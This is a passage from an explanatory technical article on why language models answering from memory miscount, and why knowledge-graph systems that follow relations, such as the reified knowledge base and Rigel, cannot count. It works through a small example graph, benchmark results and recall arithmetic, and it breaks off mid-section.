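# Why language models miscount, and why following relations in a knowledge graph does not count either

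## What counting and comparison questions ask of a system

Question-answering systems take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. Some look facts up in a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts about people, places and works. Others rely on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Sen, Aji and Saffari (2022) reported in *Mintaka* that language models with no other source of information had particular trouble with questions that need numerical operations such as counts. They also reported that systems working over a knowledge graph could only follow relations from one fact to another, and so missed answers even when the graph held all the necessary facts.

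Mintaka is a set of 20,000 questions that crowd workers wrote with no restriction on sources, with answers linked to Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Sen and colleagues use "language model-only" for a system that receives only the question, without documents, a graph or a calculator. Researchers call this closed-book question answering. The model answers from memory, using only what is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted.

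### Eight facts and five questions

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose a director, D, has made two films. F1 had a budget of 8 million and stars the actors A and B. F2 had a budget of 12 million and stars B and C. Eight triples hold all of this:

- (D, directed, F1) and (D, directed, F2)
- (F1, budget, 8 million) and (F2, budget, 12 million)
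- (F1, stars, A) and (F1, stars, B)
- (F2, stars, B) and (F2, stars, C)

The director, the films and the actors are entities, which are the nodes of the graph, while the budgets are plain values. A hop is one step along a relation from one set of entities to the next. From {D}, the relation *directed* leads to {F1, F2}, and *stars* then leads to {A, B, C}. Hops can also run backwards. *Complex Sequential Question Answering* (Saha, Pahuja and colleagues, 2018) collects questions from both ends of a relation, so one triple about Google and its chief executive answers both "who runs Google?" and "which company does Sundar Pichai run?". Relation following means starting at the entities a question names and taking one or more hops.

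Here are five questions for the little graph.

| Question | Path through the graph | Operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted in D's films? | D → films → actors | none | A, B, C |
| How many actors appeared in D's films? | D → films → actors | count | 3 |
| Which film cost more, F1 or F2? | each film → its budget | comparison | F2 |
| Which of D's films was the most expensive? | D → films → budgets | superlative | F2 |
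| How much more did F2 cost than F1? | each film → its budget | subtraction | 4 million |

Every row uses the same kind of lookup, which starts at a named entity and follows one or two relations. The hops end at the answer only for the question about who acted. Reaching {A, B, C} answers that question, but the count question needs a number rather than three names, and no further hop will find it because 3 is not a node in the graph. The same is true of 4 million. The failure is less visible in comparison and superlative questions. F2 is in the graph and the hops pass through it, but they also pass through F1, and following *budget* does not favour the larger figure.

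Reaching the right neighbourhood is seldom the obstacle. For Mintaka questions with linked entities, Sen and colleagues found a path of at most two hops between question and answer 97% of the time. (This is an upper bound, because a path can exist without being the one the question calls for.)

If D had ten films, the comparison would still need only two budgets, but the superlative would need all ten. The two look the same here only because D has two films. Missing facts also affect the questions differently. If F1's budget is deleted, a program that picks the largest known budget still returns F2, by luck. If (F2, stars, C) is deleted, the actor count drops to 2. A missing relevant fact almost always changes a count, which is a large part of why counting is harder than it looks.

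### The wider family of operations

Published lists of operations differ more in labels than in substance. *A Survey on Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Lan, He and colleagues, 2021) lists counting, and ranking for comparatives and superlatives. *KG2Code* (2026) lists "length calculation" (counting the items in a result), numerical comparison, list sorting and set operations. Sorting D's films in the example graph by budget gives the second most expensive, F1. Intersecting the two casts, a set operation, gives B, the one actor in both films.

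Some questions also require using the result of one operation in another. Saha and colleagues include questions such as how many rivers flow through at least a given number of countries. The equivalent for D would be "How many actors appear in at least two of D's films?" To answer it, a program must count how many of D's films each actor appears in, discard actors with fewer than two, and count those who remain, which gives 1.

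Researchers tend to call both questions with many hops and questions with operations "complex", although the two are difficult in different ways. Lan and colleagues give an example with both difficulties, which is to find the first wife of the TV producer nominated for *The Jeff Probst Show*. A system can get a list of his wives by following two hops, along *nominee* and then *spouse*, with a filter for TV producers in between. Picking the first wife also requires comparing the wedding dates, an operation that a system that only follows relations cannot perform.

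*Enriching Knowledge Bases with Counting Quantifiers* (Mirza, Razniewski and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5% to 10% of the test questions from 2003, 2004 and 2007 in TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search and question answering, were count questions, which typically begin "How many". *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (Ghosh, Razniewski and Weikum, 2022) gives the same range for "popular" question sets but cites the 2018 paper for it, so the figure rests on one analysis of test sets that are now around twenty years old. It is probably right as an order of magnitude. Mintaka can't be used to check it, because Sen and colleagues fixed the share of count questions at exactly a tenth by commissioning 250 on each of eight topics.

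Ghosh and colleagues also gathered several thousand count questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and recorded how the search engine handled them. Google answered about 2% from its own knowledge graph, highlighted a number in a text snippet for 54%, and gave no direct answer for the remaining 44%.

### Queries and tokens

SPARQL is the standard language for querying graphs of triples. *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, is a draft update to the 2013 standard. A query consists of triple patterns with variables in place of the unknowns, and the database returns every match. SPARQL can also count, sort, group and do arithmetic on those matches, so a short query can cover any of the five questions about D, including the operation it requires.

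A language model has no separate stage for any of this. It takes in the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

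$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the first token of the answer to "How many actors appeared in D's films?" is a digit, the model has to recall the films and both casts, detect that B is in each, and count the actors, all within the computation that scores that digit. A "4" may also score well merely because similar sentences in the training text often contained a 4. The task is easier if the model writes out the cast before the number, because later tokens can then depend on the names already written. Current models commonly write out long working like this, and many can also run code.

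### Three steps, three kinds of error

Whatever the machinery, a correct answer to a question of this sort depends on finding every relevant fact, choosing the operation, and carrying it out. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, study questions about the activity logs of AI agents, but their formula carries over to graphs. Slightly simplified, it is

$$y^* = g(S^*), \qquad S^* = \{\, i : \phi(i) = 1 \,\}.$$

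The set $S^*$ contains everything that satisfies the condition $\phi$, and $g$ is the operation applied to that set. For the actor count, $\phi$ is true of anyone who appears in a film by D, $S^*$ is {A, B, C}, and $g$ returns the size of the set.

The simplest reason a system fails to find a fact is that the store lacks it. In 2018, Wikidata listed only four of President Garfield's seven children by name, as Mirza and colleagues noted, so even a correct count of the listed children gave four. In other cases, the store contains the fact but the search misses it. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) describes a system that is asked how many papers in a collection apply to the legal domain. The system ranks passages by their similarity to the question, but one relevant passage ranks too low, so the system undercounts. Longer chains of reasoning did not help, because the system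 stopped searching once it had part of the evidence.

A set can also contain too many items, or its contents can depend on a decision that nobody made explicitly. Ghosh and colleagues asked Wikidata how many songs John Lennon wrote for the Beatles, using a SPARQL query written by an expert, and got 160. That total includes songs he co-wrote with Paul McCartney. Whether those should count depends on $\phi$, and a reader can't tell from the number alone whether they were included.

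A system can have the right facts and still choose the wrong operation. Adding the sizes of D's two casts gives 4 because it counts B twice, but the answer should count each person once. Sorting the budgets in the wrong direction wrongly returns F1 as the most expensive film. A system that only follows relations has no operations to choose from, so it returns both films.

Yang and colleagues give a clear example of errors in carrying out the operation. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B a complete log of 150 steps and asked how often each type of action occurred. It got five of the eight counts wrong. When the same model only had to specify what to count, and an ordinary program did the counting, all eight were right. The model had to classify each step in the log as well as tally it, so the five wrong counts could include errors of both kinds. But its own specification selected the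 right steps, so tallying is the more likely cause.

The cause of an error is rarely clear from the wrong answer alone. An incorrect count of 2 actors, for example, could come from a missing triple or a counting mistake. Experimenters can narrow down the cause by giving the system exactly the relevant facts, so that any remaining errors come from choosing the wrong operation or executing it incorrectly. If they also name the operation, only execution errors remain.

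In studies that separate the causes of failure, selecting the wrong records is a bigger problem than one might expect. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about police reports, consumer complaints and hospital discharge notes. Each model received about 40 records, which included all the ones it needed and some irrelevant ones. Two of the researchers then took a sample of questions that most systems had failed and assigned one main cause of failure to each. Selecting the wrong records accounted for 72.5% of the failures on aggregation questions, which turn many records into one value. The models were mostly older or open-weight ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a smaller comparison, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro beat one of them by more than 34 points, so the overall failure rate is surely lower for the best models of late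 2026. It is harder to say whether the mix of causes has also changed.

*QO-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on 785 questions about corporate events in the news and divides errors into parsing, retrieval and aggregation, close to the three steps above. Even with the supporting articles in its prompt, the model recovered only 56.2% of the correct results on counting and grouping questions, and the paper concludes that executing operations is a core bottleneck in its own right. In a third of the failures across all question types, the model had the right article but mislabelled the event, for instance taking the announcement of a merger for its completion. In 27% it left items out, and in 18% it mistook the publication date for the date of the event. Most of these are mistakes about which facts belong in the set, made before any counting starts, so on this reading the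 two benchmarks largely agree, despite the paper's conclusion.

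## Language models answering from memory: the Mintaka test

A model answering from memory has no records in its prompt, so it has to produce every relevant fact itself and then count them, often without writing any down. Mintaka's 2022 results show that models of the time did this badly, although one column is easy to misread.

### Writing the questions

Sen and colleagues recruited 516 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task asked a worker to write five questions of one type on one topic, such as superlatives about movies. The eight topics ranged from geography and politics to video games.

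Eight of the nine question types are complex: count, comparative, superlative, ordinal ("What is the third longest river in the USA?"), multi-hop, intersection (two or more conditions at once), difference (a condition with a negation, as in "Which Mario Kart game did Yoshi not appear in?") and yes/no. The ninth type, generic, had no instructions about complexity, and most of its questions are simple lookups, such as where Michael Phelps was born. Generic questions make up a fifth of the set, and each complex type makes up a tenth.

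For count questions, workers gave a number and named the things they had counted. If they had counted more than five, they needed to name only five, so the answer to "How many cities have hosted a Summer Olympics?" could be 23 with five cities listed. For every answer, two other workers independently matched each name to its Wikidata entry, and a third stepped in when they disagreed.

### The 2022 scores

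Sen and colleagues kept 4,000 questions for testing and scored each system by hits@1, the share of questions for which its first answer is correct. Three of their eight English baselines answer from memory, all of them versions of Google's language model T5. They fine-tuned plain T5 by training it further on Mintaka's training questions. They tested closed-book T5, which had already been trained to answer factual questions without documents, both before and after fine-tuning it on Mintaka.

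Two other systems are useful for comparison. A passage retriever searches Wikipedia and copies its answer from one of the 50 best-matching passages. Rigel predicts which relations to follow from the entities in the question and returns the entities it reaches.

| System | Generic | Superlative | Comparative | Yes/no | Count | All nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 24% | 31% | 55% | 67% | 5% | 28% |
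| Closed-book T5, untuned | 31% | 28% | 25% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Closed-book T5, fine-tuned | 41% | 42% | 58% | about 70% | 9% | 38% |
| Passage retriever, trained | 31% | 29% | 47% | 39% | 40% | 31% |
| Rigel | 19% | 13% | 43% | 0% | 50% | 20% |

The best system overall, fine-tuned closed-book T5, got only 9% of the count questions right. Rigel, which cannot count, got 50%.

The explanation is a scoring rule in the paper's appendix. For count questions, Sen and colleagues accept the entities being counted in place of the number. For example, a system can answer "How many Academy Awards has Jake Gyllenhaal been nominated for?" with "Academy Award for Best Supporting Actor" instead of 1. Because hits@1 is computed from only the first answer, a single name appears to be enough even when the set has several members. In the example of director D, "A" would be marked correct for "How many actors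 appeared in D's films?".

Rigel can only return entities, so it got count questions right only by naming something that belonged in the set. Its 50% on these questions therefore measures how well it follows relations. Naming any one of several entities is also easier than an ordinary lookup, which probably explains why Rigel did so much better here than on generic questions. Count questions contribute about 5 percentage points of its 20% overall score, so marking them as failures lowers that score to about 15%.

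The passage retriever's 40% count score is also doubtful. The retriever copies a stretch of text, which could be a numeral or a name, and the published scores do not separate the two. Training on Mintaka raised its count score from 3% to 40% but its generic score only from 27% to 31%. With such a large gain in the count score, it looks more like the retriever learned what kind of answer is accepted than how to count.

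### How far the columns can be compared

Rigel has two overall scores in the paper: 29% on the 2,809 test questions it could in principle answer, and 20% on all 4,000. The breakdown by type does not specify which set it covers, but the question mix settles the matter. Rigel averaged 20.9% across the eight complex types, which make up four fifths of the set, and 19% on the generic questions that make up the rest. Together these give

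$$0.8 \times 0.209 + 0.2 \times 0.19 \approx 0.205,$$

which matches the 20% within rounding and is far from 29%. The figures by type therefore cover all questions, with unanswerable ones marked wrong. The same check works for the other systems.

Every system faced the same questions, so the T5 scores can be compared with one another. The test set has roughly 400 count questions, so a score of 9% has a sampling error of about three points either way. Comparing T5 with Rigel on counts makes no sense, because Rigel never produced a number. The 9% is also a weaker result than it looks, because under the lenient rule a model could earn credit by naming one member of the set.

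Comparative and yes/no questions have a different problem. They usually offer two possible answers, so random guessing scores about 50%, as Sen and colleagues point out. Suppose a system can really answer a share $k$ of such questions and flips a coin on the rest. Its score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2s - 1.$$

On that assumption, fine-tuned closed-book T5 could answer only 16% of the comparative questions and around 40% of the yes/no questions. The untuned version scored 3% on yes/no questions, far below chance, presumably because it had earlier been trained to reply with names and dates. Much of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning to answer "yes" or "no".

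Fine-tuned closed-book T5 did as well on superlatives as on generic questions, even though a superlative nominally requires comparing every member of a set. Many texts name the longest river or the tallest mountain outright, so a model can recall the answer without comparing anything. When the answer was less likely to be written down, the model tended to give a related but wrong one. Asked for the second Marvel Cinematic Universe film in chronological order, it answered "Thor: The Dark World", which is another Marvel film.

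### Why a count needs the whole set

Some counts are written down too. A biography may mention that Garfield had seven children, and a model can repeat that number as a single fact. But for many count questions, no training text states the number, or different texts state different numbers because the total has changed. The model then has to recall every item in the set.

Recalling a complete set is much harder than recalling one fact. If a model recalls each of $n$ members independently with probability $p$, it recalls all of them with probability $p^n$.

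| Chance of recalling each member | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 75% | 24% | 6% | under 1% |

A model that recalls each member of a ten-member set 95% of the time recalls all ten 60% of the time, misses exactly one 32% of the time, and otherwise misses two or more. Missing one member makes the count wrong, even though a list of the other nine is still useful to most readers.

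Recent research provides a check on whether 95% is realistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, separating facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counted as recalled only if the model could correctly answer four questions about it without that passage, two phrased in the direction of the original text and two in reverse.

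GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. So 95% is about right for storage but too high for recall. If a model had a 75% chance of recalling each member of a set of ten, it would recall all ten only about 6% of the time. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. If thinking raised the chance of recalling each member to 85%, the model would recall all ten about 20% of the time.

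These conversions are rough. The four-question standard is strict, so a model will often answer one question correctly about a fact that fails the standard. But each question in the experiment pointed to a particular fact, while a count question gives no hint about individual members.

The reverse questions are especially relevant to counting. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can recall that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot name the band when asked who played their first gig there. Counting the bands that started at the Boardwalk would require the same step from the club to the bands. Models did no worse on reverse questions when they could choose from a list of options, so a model might recognise a member of the set that it could not name without the list.

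### Uneven recall

Members of a set are rarely equally famous, and a correct count can depend on whether the model includes the least famous ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence with ElephantBench, a benchmark of 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A response is complete if it includes every documented answer and nothing incorrect, and partial if it includes only some of them.

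The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, answered 52.4% of the questions completely and 45.3% partially, and failed altogether on 2.4%. If it recalls the two accounts independently, those figures fit recall rates of about 95% for the dominant account and 55% for the less common one. Pan and colleagues also counted the documents in a collection of web text that support each account. Questions with more documents for the less common account got complete answers more often, while more documents for the dominant account mainly went with fewer total failures.

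Two versions of a birth date differ from two members of a set, because a model may leave out the second version if it judges the first to be correct. But the same imbalance would be damaging in a count. Suppose a model recalls nine members of a set of ten 99% of the time and the tenth 55% of the time. The average is close to 95%, but the chance of getting all ten is 50%, compared with 60% if the model recalled every member 95% of the time.

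Variation between sets has the opposite effect. Suppose a model recalls every member of half its 20-member sets perfectly and each member of the other half with probability 90%. The average is again 95%, but the model completes 56% of the sets, compared with 36% in the table. The formula therefore gives a rough idea of how quickly errors build up, but it doesn't predict the result for any particular question.

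Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, tested directly whether models can list whole sets, using 9,045 questions whose answers are three to ten items drawn from Wikipedia tables. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model listed. GPT-5.4 scored highest among models run without thinking, at 36.5 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with thinking, reached 60.7 overall and 67.7 on questions that asked only for the items and no further details about each.

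Models' F1 scores were typically only one to three points higher on lists of three than on longer ones, and they stayed fairly level from four items to eight. This is consistent with the formula because F1 gives credit for each correct item. If a model recalls every item at the same rate, F1 stays level as lists grow, even though complete lists become rarer.

But models clearly did not recall each item independently in ListQA. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34.6 but scored zero on 39% of the questions. If each item had an independent 35% or so chance of being recalled, a three-item list would score zero 27% of the time, and longer lists less often. Badly formatted answers account for some of the zeros, but the pattern suggests that a model tends to recall much of a set or none of it. The strongest models with thinking showed this split most clearly.

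When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7. They conclude that missing knowledge is the main obstacle and that reasoning cannot make up for its absence. Calderon and colleagues put more weight on facts that the model has stored but fails to recall. The ListQA scores do not distinguish between these explanations, because the model leaves an item off its list in either case. The difference matters mainly for the remedy, since longer thinking can help a model recall a stored fact, but a missing fact has to come from outside the model.

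### Larger sets and false members

Recall can also get worse when a model has to produce more at once. *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing tables from memory, averaging 27 rows and five columns. The best model, GPT-4.1, reproduced only about 25% of the expected rows correctly, and accuracy fell as tables grew. In one test, a model gave the wrong area for Maricopa County in a table of US counties but the right area when asked about that county alone. A per-member recall rate measured with single questions may therefore overestimate recall when a model has to list a large set.

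Models can omit members of a set, which makes the count too low, but they also add members that do not belong. Four films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film, a South African prize, between 2017 and 2022. When a ListQA question asked for the winners, a model listed three of them and a fourth film that had only been nominated. If the question had been how many films won, the model would have answered correctly despite having the wrong set. Qwen 3.5 35B listed all four Academy Awards won by *All Quiet on the Western Front* and added one for visual effects, which would have made the count five.

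Models seem to leave out correct answers somewhat more often than they add wrong ones. The *MoNaCo Leaderboard* ranks models on answering 1,315 complex questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 ranks first with an F1 of 61.2. On average, 68.1% of the answers it gave were correct, and it found 59.5% of the answers it should have given. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show the same gap.

### Newer models on counts and totals

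Newer tests of memory seldom report count questions separately. The MoNaCo scores combine all question types, and ListQA requires only a list of items, not a count. Satriani and colleagues come closest to a separate report, with 49 questions that require an aggregation such as a count or an average. They score the answers by averaging two measures, one for individual cells and one for complete rows.

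| Model | Filtered lists | Aggregation, asked directly | Aggregation, model lists the data and a program computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well on aggregation as on filtered lists, but the scoring was too forgiving to show that counting from memory had stopped being a special weakness by 2025. Satriani and colleagues accepted any number within 10% of the right one, so 18 would pass for a count of 20. The answer to an aggregation question is also often a single number, while a list has many cells to get wrong.

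The last column shows the results when the model wrote out the underlying data from memory and an ordinary program carried out the operation, which removes arithmetic mistakes. Two of the three models did worse this way than when they answered directly. Part of the drop may come from questions that combine several tables, which this method did not support. Incomplete recall would also produce a drop, because the program's count misses every item the model left out, whereas a direct answer can draw on a remembered total or a good estimate.

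In 2022, Sen and colleagues attributed the low count scores to trouble with numerical operations. That explanation needs revising, because for newer models, failure to recall the set is enough to explain many wrong counts, even when the model can count correctly. All the models in these comparisons are older than the best systems of late 2026, which probably recall more.

### Guessing

In these tests, models rarely declined to answer when they lacked the facts, which made their incomplete recall more harmful. Calderon and colleagues set aside responses that made no attempt, could not be verified or were only partly right, and together these made up less than 5% of the total. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people check the answers to about 200 ListQA questions. On average, the graders accepted only 34.6% of the items that GPT-5.4 listed and 38.5% of those from Claude Opus 4.7. ListQA encourages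 guessing, because its prompt states that every list has at least three items and its scoring gives no credit for declining to answer.

Declining at the right time is probably harder for a count than for a single fact. A model that cannot recall a fact may have some signal that it is missing, but a model that has recalled nine of a set's ten members may have no signal that there is a tenth.

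## Relation following: the reified knowledge base and Rigel

Unlike a language model answering from memory, a lookup in a knowledge graph can return every member of a set that the graph holds. Rigel, which scored 50% on Mintaka's count questions by naming members of the right set, does these lookups inside a neural network. It builds on a technique that Cohen, Sun and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Scalable Neural Methods for Reasoning with a Symbolic Knowledge Base*.

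The usual alternative is to translate a question into a query and run it on a database. Training a translator requires questions paired with queries, which are expensive to write. Questions paired with answers are easier to collect, but a wrong answer doesn't show how to improve the query that produced it. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much an output would change if one number in the network changed slightly. Multiplication and addition have gradients, so Cohen and colleagues built the lookup from these operations.

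### A graph as three matrices

A vector $\mathbf{x}$ represents a set of entities, with one position for every entity in the graph. The set {D} is a vector with 1 in D's position and 0 everywhere else. A weight below 1 expresses confidence that an entity belongs to the set, and a weight above 1 means the set contains it more than once. A second vector, $\mathbf{r}$, holds a weight for each relation.

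The obvious way to store the facts is one matrix per relation, with a row and a column for each entity. For 10,000 films and 100,000 people, a table of who wrote what has a billion cells, nearly all of them zero. Software can save space by storing only the non-zero cells, as a sparse matrix. But a large graph has hundreds of relations, and a model that has not yet learned which relation a question requires must try many at once.

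The reified knowledge base needs only three sparse matrices, however many relations there are. To reify a fact is to treat it as a thing in its own right, and here each triple gets its own row. In that row, $M_{subj}$ has a 1 in the column of the triple's subject, $M_{rel}$ has a 1 in the column of its relation, and $M_{obj}$ has a 1 in the column of its object. Relation following is then

$$\text{follow}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{r}) = (\mathbf{x} M_{subj}^T \odot \mathbf{r} M_{rel}^T)\, M_{obj}.$$

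The product $\mathbf{x} M_{subj}^T$ gives every triple the weight of its subject, and $\mathbf{r} M_{rel}^T$ gives every triple the weight of its relation. The operator $\odot$ multiplies the two lists position by position, so a triple has a nonzero weight only if its subject and relation both do. Multiplying by $M_{obj}$ then adds up the weights of the triples that have the same object.

The first hop starts from {D} and follows *directed*. Two of the eight triples in the example graph keep a nonzero weight, and the resulting vector gives F1 and F2 a weight of 1 each. The second hop starts from that vector and follows *stars*.

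| Triple | Weight of subject | Weight of relation | Product | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D, directed, F1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| (D, directed, F2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| (F1, budget, 8 million) | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| (F2, budget, 12 million) | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| (F1, stars, A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| (F1, stars, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| (F2, stars, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| (F2, stars, C) | 1 | 1 | 1 | C |

B receives a weight from each film, so the result is 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The budgets also need positions in the vector, because they are objects of triples, but "12 million" is only a label there, and its size plays no part in the arithmetic.

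In a speed test with 1,000 relations, this layout ran about 50 times as fast as the quicker of two alternatives. Cohen and colleagues also loaded 43.7 million facts from Freebase, an older public knowledge graph, by splitting them across three graphics processors.

### Learning relations from answers alone

The three matrices hold the facts and stay fixed. What the model learns is how to turn a question $q$ into relation weights, one set for each hop:

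$$\mathbf{r}^t = f^t(q), \qquad \mathbf{x}^t = \text{follow}(\mathbf{x}^{t-1}, \mathbf{r}^t).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^0$ contains the entities that the question names, which the training data identify. The model represents the question as the average of ready-made vectors for its words, and each $f^t$ is a linear function of that average. After the last hop, the softmax function turns the weights in $\mathbf{x}^t$ into probabilities that add up to 1. Training compares these probabilities with the correct answers and adjusts the functions $f^t$ to reduce the mismatch.

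Suppose the answers to "Who acted in D's films?" are A, B and C, and the model has the first hop right but splits the second evenly between *stars* and *budget*. The output is 0.5 for A, 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.5 for each of the two budgets. More weight on *stars* would raise the three correct answers and more weight on *budget* would raise two wrong ones, so the gradient shifts weight towards *stars*, although nobody has labelled the question with that relation. The answers don't always identify the right relation, though. If D had also written both films, following *wrote* in the first hop would give the same answers, and the model could only learn which relation was meant from other questions.

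### What Rigel changed

Oliya, Saffari and colleagues at Amazon named Rigel in *End-to-End Entity Resolution and Question Answering Using Differentiable Knowledge Graphs* (2021). Rigel keeps the follow formula but replaces the average of word vectors with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, so word order can influence the choice of relation. The relation weights at each hop also depend on the relations already chosen.

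Rigel also chooses the number of hops. Cohen and colleagues had used a different arrangement for each set of questions. Rigel always takes the maximum number of hops and mixes the results,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_t a_t \mathbf{x}^t,$$

where the weights $a_t$ add up to 1 and depend on the question. For a question that needs two hops, a well-trained model puts nearly all the weight on $a_2$.

Rigel also changes the training for questions with several correct answers. Softmax makes the entities' weights add up to 1, whereas Rigel's training treats each entity as a separate yes-or-no decision. The target for "Who acted in D's films?" is 1 for each of A, B and C, so the targets add up to 3, the number of actors. However, the follow formula gives B a weight of 2, which is outside the 0 to 1 range where the training measure is defined. The paper's equations include no step that brings the weight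 back into that range.

Oliya and colleagues also trained Rigel to find a question's entities itself, which lowered its accuracy. On 1,375 WebQuestionsSP questions that Wikidata can answer, hits@1 was 52.4% with the correct entities supplied, 48.2% when Rigel received only the words that name them, and 45.0% when it received only the question. Some errors are unavoidable because the question is ambiguous. "What position does carlos gomez play?" could refer to any of several athletes, and following a relation from the wrong one returns the wrong fact.

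### What relation following does well

Cohen and colleagues tested the reified knowledge base on MetaQA, which has 1.2 million film questions that need one, two or three hops, and on WebQuestionsSP, which has 4,737 questions over Freebase. They compared it with systems including a key-value memory network, which compares the question with a learned vector for each fact, and PullNet, which learns to collect a small part of the graph for each question. The figures are hits@1.

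| System | MetaQA, 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value memory network | 95.8% | 25.1% | 10.1% | 46.7% |
| Reified knowledge base | 96.2% | 81.1% | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Reified knowledge base, starting entities removed from the answers | – | 95.4% | 79.7% | – |
| PullNet | 97.0% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

These scores are now dated, and PullNet scored higher even at the time. They are still interesting because learning one linear function per hop was enough to answer most three-hop questions. Rigel later reached 69.6% on WebQuestionsSP, probably in large part because it encodes questions with RoBERTa, which represents them better than an average of word vectors does.

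Removing the starting entities added 14 points on two-hop questions. Many of these ask for things like the *other* films by the director of *Pulp Fiction*. Two hops lead from the film to Quentin Tarantino and then to his films, including *Pulp Fiction*. No choice of relations excludes it, so Cohen and colleagues removed it in a separate step.

Relation following is also good at carrying a whole set through a long chain, which any system that counts needs to do. Cohen and colleagues compared the reified knowledge base with MINERVA, a system that walks from node to node and learns by trial and error to stop at one answer. On a grid where ten moves north, south, east or west lead to a single square, both scored about 99%. When they added ambiguous moves, such as "north or south", the answer could be a set of squares. MINERVA's score fell to 34.4%, while the reified knowledge base scored 73.6%.

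### A trace of the count

The two hops from D gave values of 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, which add up to 4. That is the number of paths from D to an actor. There are only 3 actors, but B is counted twice because it can be reached through either film.

The total also depends on the model's confidence. If the first hop gives *directed* a weight of 0.8, the weight of every path through it shrinks in proportion, so the result becomes 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8, and the total drops to 3.2. Rigel's mixing of hops can also produce the right number by accident. If Rigel puts half the weight on one hop and half on two, the output includes both films as well as the actors, and its entries add up to 3.

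Counting the entries above zero would avoid double counting, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these entries are exactly the entities that the weighted relations reach. But Rigel weights relations with a softmax, which gives every relation a weight above zero. If the second hop puts 0.8 on *stars* and 0.2 on *budget*, the two budgets each receive 0.2, and five entries are above zero instead of three.

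A threshold can exclude small weights like these. GNN-QE, from *Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (2022), estimates a probability for every entity and adds up the probabilities above 0.5. QTO, from *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (2022), counts the entries that exceed a threshold. If A, B and C had probabilities of 0.8, 1 and 0.8, GNN-QE would give 2.6 and QTO would give 3. QTO had much smaller percentage errors than GNN-QE on a standard test graph, although the two systems also compute their probabilities differently. Both start from a formal query, so they do not have to work out from ordinary language that a question asks for a number. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (2023), a survey of such systems, describes these size estimates as a by-product.

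The reified knowledge base and Rigel have no such step. They rank the positions of the output vector and return the top-ranked entity. In the example, softmax gives B a probability of 41% and A and C 15% each, with the rest spread over the other five nodes. Both systems therefore return "B" as the answer to "How many actors appeared in D's films?"

Database work also raises the question of whether to count B once or twice. *Cardinality Estimation over Knowledge Graphs with Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines a query's cardinality as its number of different solutions, where each solution fills in every unknown. "Which actors appeared in which of D's films?" has four solutions, one per path, so a perfect predictor of cardinality in this sense would return 4. Query languages let the query's writer choose whether to count repeated answers. To find how many countries Richard Laqueur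 studied in, *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) uses SPARQL's COUNT with the keyword DISTINCT, so Germany counts once however many German universities he attended.

However, removing duplicates is sometimes wrong. If F1 and F2 had both cost 8 million, following *budget* would lead to one value with a weight of 2. The total spent would be 16 million, but a program that discarded the duplicate would report 8 million. A model could handle the weight correctly only after identifying the operation.

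### What a chain of hops cannot express

More training would not remove the limitation, because it lies in the kind of question that hops can represent. Two hops from D define the set

$$\{\, y : \exists z \;\; \text{directed}(D, z) \wedge \text{stars}(z, y) \,\},$$

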